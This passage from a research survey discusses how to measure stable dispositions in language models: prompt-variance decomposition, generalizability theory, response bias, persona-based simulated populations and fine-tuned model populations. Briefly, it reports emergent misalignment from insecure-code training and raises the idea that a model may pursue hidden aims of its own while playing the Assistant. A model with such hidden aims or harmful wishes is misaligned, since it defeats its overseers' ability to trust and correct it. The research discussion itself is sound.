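Psychologists had a similar argument about people, the person-situation debate. Situationists doubted that character traits explain much behavior, because small changes in circumstances can have large effects. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so.

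In 2001 the psychologist William Fleeson proposed a view that has room for both traits and situations. He described a trait as a distribution of states, where a state is how a person acts at a particular moment. An extravert has quiet hours and an introvert has talkative ones, but the extravert's distribution is centered higher. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), Fleeson found that people's Big Five behavior often varies more within a person than between people. Differences between people typically accounted for only 20 to 40 percent of the variance. Whole Trait Theory later developed this idea, and *Personas Are Not People* (2026) draws on it to write behavior as

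Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where τ is the person's stable level, s(X) is the response to situation X, and ε is noise.

If a prompt is a situation, researchers should also measure how a model's responses vary across prompts. Two models could both contribute about half their endowment on average, one by contributing half under every wording and the other by contributing nearly everything when the prompt mentions friends and nearly nothing when it mentions business. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that a person's pattern of responses to situations is itself characteristic of that person. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) similarly asks whether language models' variation across contexts is inconsistency or a human-like adjustment to the setting.

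The analogy is weak in how the situations are chosen. Fleeson's participants reported on their behavior several times a day, so the situations came from their own lives. A researcher who writes 20 prompts invents the situations, and the model's distribution of behavior depends on which ones the researcher thought of. Sampling prompts from the requests that a model receives in actual use would be closer to Fleeson's method.

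### Wording that shifts every game

The argument against reading dispositions into prompt variants starts with framings that change behavior in several games at once. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares a business framing with one about sharing among friends, using three models and four social-dilemma games with the same payoffs under both framings. The friendly framing raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points, although this figure comes from rates reconstructed from published work rather than a new experiment.

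A framing effect of this size is enough to create a factor. Suppose a researcher writes ten business prompts and ten friendly ones, and the friendly ones raise cooperation by 0.30 in every game. Framing then moves each prompt's cooperation rate 0.15 above or below the average, which adds 0.0225 to the variance in each game. If the other differences among the prompts add 0.01 and are uncorrelated across games, every pair of games correlates at 0.0225/0.0325, or 0.69. All the games load at 0.83 on a single factor, which the researcher might call "cooperativeness". But the factor only separates the friendly prompts from the business ones, and it would disappear if all 20 prompts were business prompts.

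Not every reframing has such an effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested a version of the public goods game presented as investment in a community project. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94 percent of its tokens under both descriptions. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed somewhat more under the new description but was still far less cooperative than Llama. The difference between the two models therefore persisted, although the new version was run only once.

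### Separating the model from the wording

Researchers can separate the two explanations by giving the same prompts to several models, but not by studying only one. The invented percentages in the table below show how much each of three models contributes to the common pot under three framings.

| Model | Neutral | Friends | Business | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
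| Q | 70 | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| R | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Prompt average | 60 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

Model P contributes 60 points more among friends than in business. The average over all three models rises by 40 points, so 40 of P's 60 points are a shared effect of the wording and the other 20 are specific to P. Model R contributes the same amount under both framings, so its change is 40 points below the average. The model averages of 50, 70 and 60 separately measure how cooperative each model is across all the framings.

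With repeated runs, each observed score is the sum of an overall mean and four parts:

score = mean + model + prompt + (model × prompt) + run

The total variance is the sum of the prompt, model, model × prompt, and run variances. The prompt variance measures the effects of wording that all the models share. The model variance measures how much the models' stable averages differ, and the model × prompt variance, or interaction, comes from how each model responds to particular wordings. Only these last two describe differences among models. The run variance is sampling noise.

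The covariance between two games splits in the same way. When one model plays both games under many prompts, the covariance across prompts is the covariance of the shared prompt effects plus the covariance of the model's own deviations from them. To isolate the second part, the researcher subtracts the other models' average score from the model's score for each game and prompt, then repeats the factor analysis. A factor that disappears came from the shared prompt effects, while one that remains shows that the model has its own pattern of becoming more or less cooperative across games.

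This test is limited because what counts as shared depends on the models in the study. If the table had contained only P and Q, which respond to the framings identically, the whole 60-point swing would have looked like an effect of the wording. An interaction can also come from a technical fault. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested models under 32 prompt configurations and attributes one drop in accuracy to a clash between a fixed block of two worked examples, the wording and the chat format, describing the drop as a property of the testing software. An interaction is better evidence of a disposition if it recurs with new prompts that have the same meaning.

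Payoffs provide an unusually clean test, because game theory predicts that multiplying them all by the same number will change nothing. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, with payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 percent across the scales and was lowest at the smallest payoffs, while Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged only from 37 to 45 percent.

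The models also moved in different directions. Six of the ten correlations between pairs of models' response curves were negative, and the interaction between model and payoff scale had three times the variance of the effect that the models shared. By the test above, most of the sensitivity to payoff scale is specific to individual models. This does not establish a cooperative disposition, because Han and colleagues could not tell whether the models reacted to the size of the payoffs or to the way the numbers were written. A model that misreads decimals might respond oddly to 0.02 in any game. They also studied only one game, so their data do not show whether Grok would be less generous in a dictator game when the sums are tiny.

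### Framing in the dictator game

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) varied the perspective of the prompt in the dictator game. One version asked the model to advise "Player A", who divides the money. A second described the game in the third person and asked the model to take the role of Player A. A third addressed the model directly as a participant. The table gives the share of the money that five of their ten open-weight models offered in each version, calculated from the published regressions for prompts that did not ask for reasoning.

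| Model | Advises Player A | Plays Player A | Addressed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Phi 4 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 4 Scout advised Player A to keep nearly everything but gave away almost half when they took the role themselves. OLMo 2 offered about half in every version, and Gemma 3 always offered nothing. Across all ten models, about 59 percent of the variance in offers is due to differences between the models' averages, 11 percent to the shared effect of perspective, and 30 percent to the interaction between model and perspective. The interaction share includes a little estimation error, and several of the models come from the same family. Still, a study that used only the advisory version would have ranked these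 models quite differently from one that used only the role-playing version.

Cook and colleagues also disguised the game. In one version, a currency trader decides what discount to offer an institutional buyer and earns most by offering none. Offers generally moved toward zero as the descriptions became more anonymous and abstract, and both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. One possible cause, suggested by the models' written reasoning, is that the disguise made them less likely to recognize the game. Several models had recognized the standard version from the academic literature and cited its findings.

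Persona prompts had less influence than framing in most models. Descriptions of 60 fictional Americans explained 1 to 6 percent of the variance in offers for six of seven models, and 65 percent for the seventh, Gemma 3. Regressions on perspective, pot size and a request for reasoning explained 12 to 90 percent in the nine models whose offers varied. The comparison depends on how different the personas and framings are. *EigenBench* (2025), which used a neutral prompt and four sharply distinct value prompts, such as "utilitarian" and "corporate", attributed 79 percent of the variance in models' trust scores to the prompt and 21 percent to the model.

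These results could also fit the view that prompts are situations. Advising someone differs from acting for oneself, and giving an institutional buyer a discount is not much like giving a gift. A model that shares with a person and bargains with an institution may be applying one disposition to two situations, as many people would. This explanation is weaker for changes that should be irrelevant, such as writing the same payoffs in other units. Prompt variants range from trivial rewordings to different situations, and researchers need to specify which kind they are using.

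### How many prompts a score needs

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, uses the same variance components to calculate how dependable a score is. It treats the prompts in a study as a sample from all the prompts the researcher could have used. Suppose that every model answers the same n_p prompts, with n_r runs of each. The reliability of the model averages is

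G = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mp / n_p + σ²_r / (n_p n_r))

where σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mp the variance of the interaction and σ²_r the variance between runs. Extra runs shrink only the last term, while extra prompts shrink the last two.

In an invented example, a cooperation score has variances of 0.05 for models, 0.05 for the interaction and 0.15 for runs. A researcher can run at most 100 plays per model.

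| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.96 |

With a single prompt, reliability cannot exceed 0.50, no matter how many runs. Running 100 prompts once each gives the highest reliability, but estimating the interaction separately from the noise requires at least two runs per prompt.

The formula omits the shared effect of prompts because that effect raises or lowers every model's cooperation rate equally. The effect matters if each model receives different prompts, or if the researcher cares about the cooperation rate itself and not only how the models compare. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines a relative coefficient for comparing models and an absolute coefficient for measuring the rate itself. If the shared prompt variance in the example were 0.03, the absolute coefficient would be 0.38 for one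 prompt with 100 runs and 0.90 for 20 prompts with five runs each.

A study with one prompt can still report a very high reliability. Two halves of its 100 runs would agree almost perfectly, since the model's peculiar response to that prompt is the same in both. The interaction then counts as part of the true score, and the reliability becomes 0.10/0.1015, or 0.99. That figure is correct for behavior under one wording, but the reliability for cooperation in general is 0.49. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes the same inflation in essay tests, where two raters agree closely on essays about one topic but their scores predict less well how students would write on other topics.

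In a factor analysis, using a single prompt can raise or lower the correlation between two games. Suppose the models' long-run averages in the two games correlate at 0.60 and both games have the variances above. If a model's peculiar response to a wording in one game is unrelated to its response in the other, one prompt with 100 runs gives an expected correlation of only 0.30. But a model that reacts strongly to the word "friend" may do so in both games. If these peculiar responses correlate at 0.80, the expected single-prompt correlation is 0.69, above the true 0.60. With 20 prompts and five runs each, the expected correlation is 0.56 if the peculiar responses are unrelated and 0.59 if they correlate at 0.80, so the assumption matters little.

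Real variance components can be much less favorable than those in the example. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) measured eight models' preferences about their own treatment, covering 15 outcomes such as shutdown or losing memory between conversations. He used five methods, including forced choices and exchange rates between outcomes, and repeated each question five times. The score of interest was a model's profile, meaning how its preferences among the outcomes differed from those of other models.

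| Methods | Repetitions | Reliability of a model's profile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.52 |

Doubling the number of methods raised projected reliability far more than doubling the repetitions did, and Hung estimated that a reliability of 0.80 would require about 38 methods. About 88 percent of the variance that distinguished one model's profile from another's depended on the method. In simulated data with no such dependence, the figure still averaged 28 percent because some methods were less precise than others.

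Hung worked alone in a short research sprint, and only five of the eight models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis. His methods also differed by more than wording, so rewording a single game should cause less disagreement. But his forced-choice method correlated at 0.99 with a method that asked models to predict their own forced choices, while methods of different types often agreed poorly or not at all. This matters for a study using 20 prompts because the formula assumes that prompts are independent draws, and 20 paraphrases by one person may carry as little information as two or three prompts that differ more.

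Variance components estimated from a few models are very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated the reliability of a composite safety score for five models at 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

### What the interaction and the average contain

The interaction could still be mislabeled noise. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, tested this with words in place of prompts. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 kinds of scale, including how exciting, funny, moral or masculine each word seemed. Five repetitions of every rating produced 74.9 million observations. The analysis split the variance into each word's effect shared across models, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, the model × word interaction, and the noise between repetitions.

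Agreement among the models about the words accounted for 32.1 percent of the variance on average. The model × word interaction accounted for 16.9 percent on average, ranging from 4.8 percent for how positive a word is to 34.0 percent for its association with men or women. In simulated data without an interaction, its estimated share never exceeded 0.033 percent, so the models do differ in how they respond to particular words.

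These differences also carried over from one scale to another. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's peculiarities on one scale from its own peculiarities on the other 13, and then from the other models' peculiarities. The model's own peculiarities explained between 1.7 and 3.4 times as much variance. This is good evidence that models have stable, individual response patterns, but it comes from word ratings, not decisions that affect another player. Each scale also used a single prompt template, so the study did not test whether the patterns persist when the prompt is reworded. Kriegmair and Wulff leave that question open, along with whether the patterns predict behavior elsewhere.

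They treated each model's average rating as a response bias, a general preference for high or low numbers. In a study of cooperation, the average is the score the researcher wants, but it may contain a similar bias. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, estimated the size of this bias in questionnaires by giving 56 models a 300-item Big Five inventory in which about half of the statements are reverse-scored. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is scored forward and "I keep my cool" in reverse.

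A respondent with a real trait should agree with forward statements and disagree with reversed ones, or vice versa. If θ is the trait, b the response bias and m the midpoint of the scale, the average answer is θ + b on forward statements and 2m − θ + b on reversed ones. The covariance of the two averages across respondents is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so their correlation is negative if the trait varies more than the bias and positive if it varies less.

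The correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across nearly 21,000 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 across the 56 models. Meyer and colleagues calculated that bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the variation in these scores between models and 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. Some models chose high numbers and others low ones, so a general tendency to please the user does not explain the bias.

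The bias also made bad questionnaires look reliable. Across 29 scales and tasks, the consistency of the models' answers had a correlation of −0.95 with the proportion of reversed items. On scales with few or no reversed items, the correlation between items averaged 0.61, which would normally suggest a coherent trait. On balanced scales, consistency was close to zero. The pattern held when the researchers changed the order of the answer options, left earlier questions visible or read the answer probabilities directly.

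The bias was stable within each model, especially within one type of questionnaire, so it is a real difference between models. It is an "artifact", the title's word, only in the sense that it is not the trait the questionnaire is meant to measure. The study used human questionnaires, and many of the models were small. The bias was about half as large in the ten proprietary models as in the open ones (0.23 against 0.48 on the researchers' scale, with 0.09 for the average person). The study does not rule out traits that better instruments could detect.

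Behavioral tasks had the same weakness. In choices between lotteries, a preference for a certain label can look like a taste for risk, and the same error can occur in economic games with labeled options. Suppose that in ten games the cooperative option is always "A". Across models, preference for the letter A has a variance of 0.05, and each game adds another 0.05 of variance in cooperation that is unrelated to the other games. Every pair of games then correlates at 0.50, although no model has a general tendency to cooperate. The first component explains 55 percent of the variance, twice what noise alone could produce with 25 models.

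Averaging over more prompts does not remove a model's preference for A if all the prompts use the same labels, because the preference shifts the model's average under every wording. Swapping the labels in half the plays of each game cancels it. Han and colleagues always labeled cooperation "Option B", so some of the differences they found in average cooperation could reflect a preference for a letter.

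## Personas as simulated individuals

Researchers can get around the shortage of models by using personas as rows. They write several hundred personal descriptions, place each one at the top of a prompt, and have a single model answer the same questions or play the same games in the role of each person. One model can then supply as many rows as a large study of people.

### 1,250 respondents from one model

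Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, built each respondent from one of 50 short biographies, one of five introductions to the question and one of five answer formats, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. The biographies came from a collection of dialogues and had lines such as "I like to remodel homes". The combinations gave 1,250 respondents per model. A later version of the preprint covers 18 models, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025.

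Every respondent answered 419 items, drawn from a 300-item and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and 11 tests of related matters such as aggression and creativity. The model answered each item separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and the researchers recorded the option with the highest probability.

They then checked whether the scores behaved like measurements of traits. If both questionnaires measure extraversion, a respondent's two extraversion scores should correlate strongly (convergent validity). That correlation should also be stronger than the one between extraversion on one questionnaire and a different trait, such as agreeableness, on the other (discriminant validity). Serapio-García and colleagues required the first correlation to exceed the second by at least 0.40 on average. In the table, the last column is the first figure minus the second.

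| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Margin over different traits | Different traits, two questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

None of the base models, which are trained only to predict text, gave usable scores. Among the models trained to follow instructions, the larger ones did best, and their scores also correlated with scores on other tests roughly as human scores do. For instance, more agreeable personas reported less aggression.

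The last column shows that, in GPT-4o, personas' scores on different traits have an average absolute correlation of 0.42. If all five traits correlated that strongly in a consistent direction, a single component would explain (1 + 4 × 0.42)/5, or 54 percent, of the variance. Human Big Five traits correlate only weakly. The simulated people seem to differ along one broad dimension much more than real people do, perhaps in how pleasant and well-adjusted they sound.

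The table also has fewer independent respondents than its 1,250 rows suggest, because each biography appears in 25 of them. If those 25 rows correlate at 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.9, or 22.6, and the table is equivalent to about 55 independent respondents. If the 25 rows differ a great deal, the cause can only be the introduction or the answer format, so a persona's score depends partly on how the question is presented. A sample of 1,250 individuals would require a different biography for each row.

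### Generic and demographic personas

More persona descriptions do not help if they contain the wrong information. *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) compared two kinds of persona in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 150 generic personas came from the same dialogue collection as the biographies above. The 1,000 demographic personas described real participants in a BBC personality survey by age, sex, ethnic background, country, education, occupation, income, relationship status and number of children. Each persona answered 104 items.

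The generic personas did better, although there were far fewer of them. Petrov and colleagues measured internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who agree with one item on a scale also agree with the others. The usual minimum alpha is 0.70. With generic personas, GPT-4 met it on all 13 subscales and GPT-3.5 on 11. With demographic personas, GPT-4 met it on four and GPT-3.5 on three, and some values fell between 0.10 and 0.50.

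A likely reason is that a person's age, job and income do little to predict whether that person is anxious or talkative. The demographic personas mostly gave socially desirable answers, describing themselves as agreeable, conscientious and calm, so there were few differences between them for a factor to explain.

Petrov and colleagues also fitted the five-factor structure directly. For GPT-4 with demographic personas, the covariance matrix had a negative eigenvalue and the calculation failed, probably because the factors were almost indistinguishable from one another. In the models' data generally, the items had smaller loadings and the factors correlated more strongly than in the human data. With generic personas, both models produced much higher correlations among the Big Five than humans did.

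Results have not changed much with newer models. GPT-4o, which came out after the models in that comparison, matched the best earlier result with generic personas, and Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that validity may level off once models are large enough. Vogelsmeier and colleagues simulated students with models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash, and these students also showed fewer clear distinctions between traits than the questionnaire was designed to measure. All these models are now several generations old.

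### Whose traits does the factor describe?

Even a clean factor with good validity figures may not be a trait of the model. Suppose 500 personas play ten games and one factor links all ten. The researcher may have written that factor into the persona descriptions, for example by calling some personas kind and others greedy. Or the model may have learned from its training text that someone who volunteers at an animal shelter is also likely to share money and trust strangers. The factor would then summarize what the model has learned about human traits. Similarly, a factor analysis of one novelist's characters would reveal the novelist's view of people, but little about how generous the novelist is.

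A second part of the work by Serapio-García and colleagues illustrates both possibilities. They described personas with 104 trait adjectives at nine levels of intensity, for example from "extremely unfriendly" to "extremely friendly". The adjectives come from a list that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg derived from factor analyses of human ratings. Under agreeableness, the list includes both "cooperative" and "altruistic". A researcher who uses these words to raise a persona's agreeableness therefore raises both traits together, so if a factor in the results joins cooperation and altruism, the prompts had already linked them.

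But when the prompt sets only one trait, any change in the other four has to come from what the model associates with the adjectives in the prompt. This design can therefore separate what the researcher wrote from what the model added. In one of the Flan-PaLM models, openness stayed near the middle of the scale whichever other trait the prompt targeted. Conscientiousness and neuroticism changed the most when the prompt targeted other traits, though less than when it targeted them directly.

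### Predicting one questionnaire from another

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, took this approach further by replacing invented descriptions with data from 272 Taiwanese university students. The students had filled in seven questionnaires, on empathy, mood, peace of mind, personality, views of the self, life satisfaction and loneliness. Each prompt listed one student's answers to one questionnaire, and the model had to answer the other six as that student. This was repeated with each questionnaire in the prompt. The 14 models were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

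Students' answers about empathy don't mention loneliness, so if the loneliness scores a model predicts from them correlate with empathy as real loneliness does, the model must have supplied the connection. Hsu and colleagues compared these correlations with the students' own across 16 subscales. The larger models matched the human pattern well. For the largest instruction-tuned Qwen model, the agreement was 0.81, where 1 would mean an exact match in which relationships were stronger and which were weaker.

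The larger models also produced stronger correlations than those found in people. Hsu and colleagues measured this with the slope of a line relating the model's correlations to the human ones, where a slope of 1 means equal strength. The slopes ranged from 0.52 in the smallest instruction-trained model to 1.53 in the largest. At a slope of 1.5, a human correlation of 0.20 becomes about 0.30, if the line passes through zero. For ten games that all correlate at 0.20 in people, the first component would then explain 37 percent of the variance among personas, compared with 28 percent among people.

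Any respondent that gives its best guess can be expected to exaggerate correlations somewhat. Loneliness depends on many things besides life satisfaction, so two equally satisfied people can differ greatly in how lonely they are. A model given only their life satisfaction has no basis for distinguishing them, so it gives both the typical answer. The simulated data therefore lack the variation that weakens the correlation in human data. The resulting personality structure looks cleaner than the human one, with higher communalities and a stronger first factor, and a researcher could easily mistake this for better measurement.

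Measurement error in the human answers also weakens the human correlations, so Hsu and colleagues corrected for it. With one score per questionnaire, models of at least 7 billion parameters still had slopes of 1.19 to 1.39. With all 16 subscales, the corrected slopes fell to between 0.62 and 0.92, but several subscales have only two items, so their reliability estimates are poor and the correction is probably too large. With only the five most reliable subscales, the slopes were between 1.22 and 1.36. In an earlier study, Liu and colleagues gave models people's Big Five answers, had them predict nine other scales, and found corrected slopes near 1. There is therefore good evidence that models exaggerate the raw correlations, but researchers still dispute how much of the exaggeration goes beyond removing noise.

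Hsu and colleagues used several controls that a study of games could borrow.

- They tested for copying. Pairs of subscales from the same questionnaire have relevant answers in the prompt, so copying should make them match the human correlations more closely. The average error was 0.29 for those pairs and 0.28 for pairs from different questionnaires.
- They removed the questionnaires' names, in case the model was recalling published results. On a subset of 50 students, the largest instruction-trained Qwen model still had an agreement of 0.75 and a slope of 1.40.
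- They built 243 artificial personality profiles in a factorial design, which is the number needed to combine three levels of each of five traits. In such a design the traits are uncorrelated across profiles, so the descriptions can't be the source of any correlation in the results. The profiles' settings could be read almost perfectly from the model's internal activations. According to Hsu and colleagues, this shows that the model responds to the persona it is given, and does not rule out learned assumptions about how traits go together.

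They also looked for this correlation structure inside the models. For each subscale, they gave the model personas that scored very high or very low on it and took the average difference in internal activations as the subscale's direction. Subscales that correlate in people should have similar directions. In the largest instruction-trained Qwen model, the similarities between directions correlated at 0.66 with the human correlations. Similarity in question wording explained almost none of the match across the 14 models. In base models the correlation never exceeded 0.14, yet the largest base model also exaggerated human correlations, with a slope of 1.28. A model can apparently produce human-like correlations without this kind of internal organization, at least as far as the method can detect it.

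The study cannot show that the internal directions cause the answers, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. It covers 14 models from two families and students from one country. Its result still counts against reading a persona factor as a trait of the model. A model can reproduce the human pattern among traits that the prompt never mentions, so its knowledge of people alone could be expected to produce a human-like factor among personas.

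### Telling a model to be cooperative

In studies of social behavior, a persona prompt can write a factor into the data even more directly. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) told GPT-3.5 what kind of person it was before it played each game. An altruistic persona might be a "selfless philanthropist", and a competitive one a "ruthless equities trader". Two other groups had cooperative and selfish personas, and a control group had prompts with no such description. Each of the five groups had three role prompts, and each role prompt appeared with 30 random combinations of details such as option labels, capitalization and the partner's pronoun, which gave 450 simulated participants.

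All of them played a dictator game and a six-round prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner always cooperated, always defected, or opened with either cooperation or defection and then copied the participant's previous choice. The table gives the group averages.

| Role in the prompt | Prisoner's dilemma: % of rounds cooperating | Dictator: % given away |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67 | 44 |
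| Cooperative | 62 | 38 |
| Control | 56 | 18 |
| Selfish | 41 | 5 |
| Competitive | 34 | 3 |

The groups rank in the same order in both games, and their averages correlate at 0.95. Phelps and Russell were asking whether a model can turn a verbal description into fitting behavior, and this result indicates that it can. The correlation would not be evidence of a general disposition to cooperate, because the researchers chose roles that differ in cooperativeness and the game instructions told the model to make decisions "consistent with the role outlined earlier".

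The effect is smaller for single games, because the partner's strategy, the option labels and chance all add variation within each group. The published averages and standard deviations imply that the role prompts alone would produce a correlation of about 0.18 between one prisoner's dilemma and one dictator game. Averaging more games per participant would raise this correlation.

Strong role prompts create a factor in the same way as business and friendly framings, and it can be even larger. Suppose half of the personas are altruistic and cooperate 80 percent of the time in each of ten games, while the other half are selfish and cooperate 20 percent of the time. If the role accounts for three-quarters of the variance in every game and the rest is unrelated across games, every pair of games correlates at 0.75, and one component explains more than three-quarters of the total variance. Parallel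 analysis would keep this component, and a second sample of personas would replicate it with near-perfect congruence between the loadings, but these checks would not reveal that the researcher's prompts created the factor.

The simplest control is to subtract each role's average from its members' scores and repeat the analysis. In the invented example, this reduces the correlation from 0.75 to zero. Phelps and Russell published their data, and the same 450 participants played both games, so anyone could apply this control to them. However, participants within a group differ mostly in labels, letter case and wording, so any remaining correlation would reflect differences between prompt variants. Studying differences between characters would require combining each role with many biographies.

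A second control is to use descriptions that do not mention cooperation. If a cooperation factor appears among people who remodel homes or keep aquariums, the researcher did not write it into the descriptions, though the model's knowledge of people may still have supplied it. A third control is to vary related traits independently. A researcher could make personas generous or stingy, trusting or suspicious, and forgiving or vengeful in all eight combinations. If generosity raises only giving in the dictator game and trust raises only the amount sent in the trust game, the model treats the traits as separate, and a general factor found with simple "altruistic" and "selfish" prompts came from the prompts. If every trait raises cooperation in every game, the model connects them.

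Dropping the instruction to stay in role also helps, as does adding a column unrelated to cooperation, such as a choice between a sure payment and a lottery. A factor that also loads on the lottery choice is broader than cooperation.

Results from the prisoner's dilemma suggest that a single factor would miss differences in how personas respond to their partners. In all three versions of GPT-3.5, cooperative personas cooperated much more with a partner who opened with cooperation than with one who opened with defection. In the latest version, altruistic personas cooperated at least 75 percent of the time whatever the partner did. The two groups' overall averages differ by only five points, even though the altruists were generous unconditionally and the cooperators reciprocated. Separate columns for each type of partner would preserve this difference.

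### The persona selection model

The strongest theoretical support for the persona method comes from *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic. The paper argues that an AI assistant is best understood as a character, an idea it acknowledges several others had proposed. While learning to predict text, a model learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in it, much as an author must understand the characters in a story. Later training then selects one character, the Assistant, to speak to users.

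They describe this later training as a form of Bayesian updating, which can be written as

P(character | training) ∝ P(character) × P(trained responses | character)

Each training example makes characters who would have responded that way more probable. Suppose, for illustration, that the model initially gives a conscientious Assistant a probability of 0.90 and a malicious one 0.10. A training example then contains code with a hidden security flaw, which a conscientious character would write 1 percent of the time and a malicious one 30 percent of the time. Multiplying each character's initial probability by its chance of writing the code gives 0.009 and 0.03, so the probability of a malicious Assistant rises to 0.77. Experimenters have found that training models to write insecure code makes some of them express a wish to harm people, which the theory explains naturally.

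The circularity objection is that a factor among personas only reflects what the model has learned about which human traits go together. If Marks and colleagues are right, what the model has learned also shapes the Assistant. If a model has learned that generous people tend to be trusting, training it to be generous would make its Assistant more trusting as well. *A Case for Model Persona Research* defines personas loosely as "collections of correlated propensities", or bundles of traits that occur together in the training text. A factor analysis of personas is meant to find very similar bundles.

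If companies start from similar text and select different characters from a similar range, the theory also implies that personas within one model should differ on the same dimensions as the companies' default assistants. Researchers could test this by finding the factors in a persona table from one model and checking whether the same factors describe the differences in a table of many distinct models given neutral prompts.

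Evidence from inside models gives the theory some support. Marks and colleagues cite findings that models use the same internal features for the Assistant's sarcasm or secrecy as for those traits in characters from ordinary text. They also cite a study of 275 roles by Lu and colleagues, which found a dimension with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful, professional human types, and found that the base models already had this dimension. However, researchers may find reused features more easily than features that arise in later training, because reused features are probably easier to interpret. Marks and colleagues note that this would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

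Some behavior fits poorly with the view that personas are simulated individuals. Assistants have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and have contradicted themselves within a few lines about whether 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the model simulating its character badly, as an author of limited skill might.

*The Persona Selection Model* describes a distribution of possible Assistants, which the conversation so far can shift, and does not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona across contexts. A default prompt therefore samples from a range of characters, and a researcher still needs many prompts to find the center of the distribution. The paper also does not claim that models always stay in character. The largest open question is how complete its account is. At one extreme, the language model is a neutral simulator, and everything the Assistant does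 comes from the character. At the other, the language model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. In that case, factors among personas would describe the role it plays and could fail to predict what it does when its own aims are at stake.

The persona method has two further difficulties. First, a researcher who gives a description to a trained assistant may get the described person, or may get the Assistant acting as that person. The desirable answers of the demographic personas in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could come from the Assistant's own manner where the description left details out. Second, the Assistant may have traits that few characters in the training text possess. Marks and colleagues give the examples of comfort with being turned off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. The latter matters for cooperation because an assistant in a prisoner's dilemma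 may face another instance of the same model, a situation that the people described in personas have never faced.

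## Fine-tuned versions of one model as a population

A persona prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged. A researcher can also create a population by fine-tuning many copies of the model, each to show more of a different trait, such as honesty, narcissism or cooperativeness. The researcher then measures every copy on every trait and factor-analyzes the table, which has one row per copy.

Comparing fine-tuned versions of one model tests whether training that raises one disposition also raises others. This is an experiment rather than a survey of released models, so the researcher knows what made the versions differ. But as with role prompts, the researcher's choices can shape the factors.

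### Twenty-four traits, pushed four ways

The largest study of this kind is by Hunter and colleagues, who chose 24 traits from personality psychology and AI safety. For each trait they prepared 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, along with pairs of example answers, one high in the trait and one low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the answers. To keep the traits distinct, they scored every example answer on all the other traits and replaced questions whose paired answers also differed on another trait.

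They pushed models toward each trait in four ways. Two methods changed the prompt, adding either an instruction to show the trait or eight example answers that show it. The other two changed the weights, through either fine-tuning on the 50 high-trait answers or reinforcement learning with the trait score as the reward. The three starting models were Qwen3.5-9B, the same model before its training as an assistant (Qwen3.5-9B-Base), and Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Qwen3.5-9B received all four methods and the other two models received three each, which makes ten combinations of model and method, or 240 runs for 24 traits.

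A language model rated each test answer from 0 to 100 on the trait in question. Hunter and colleagues put these ratings on a logit scale, which stretches both ends of the range. A rise from 90 to 98 counts for almost five times as much as a rise from 50 to 58, because a model already near the top has little room to move. They then subtracted the unaltered model's score and divided by a standard deviation. Spillover, the change in a trait other than the target, was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the target.

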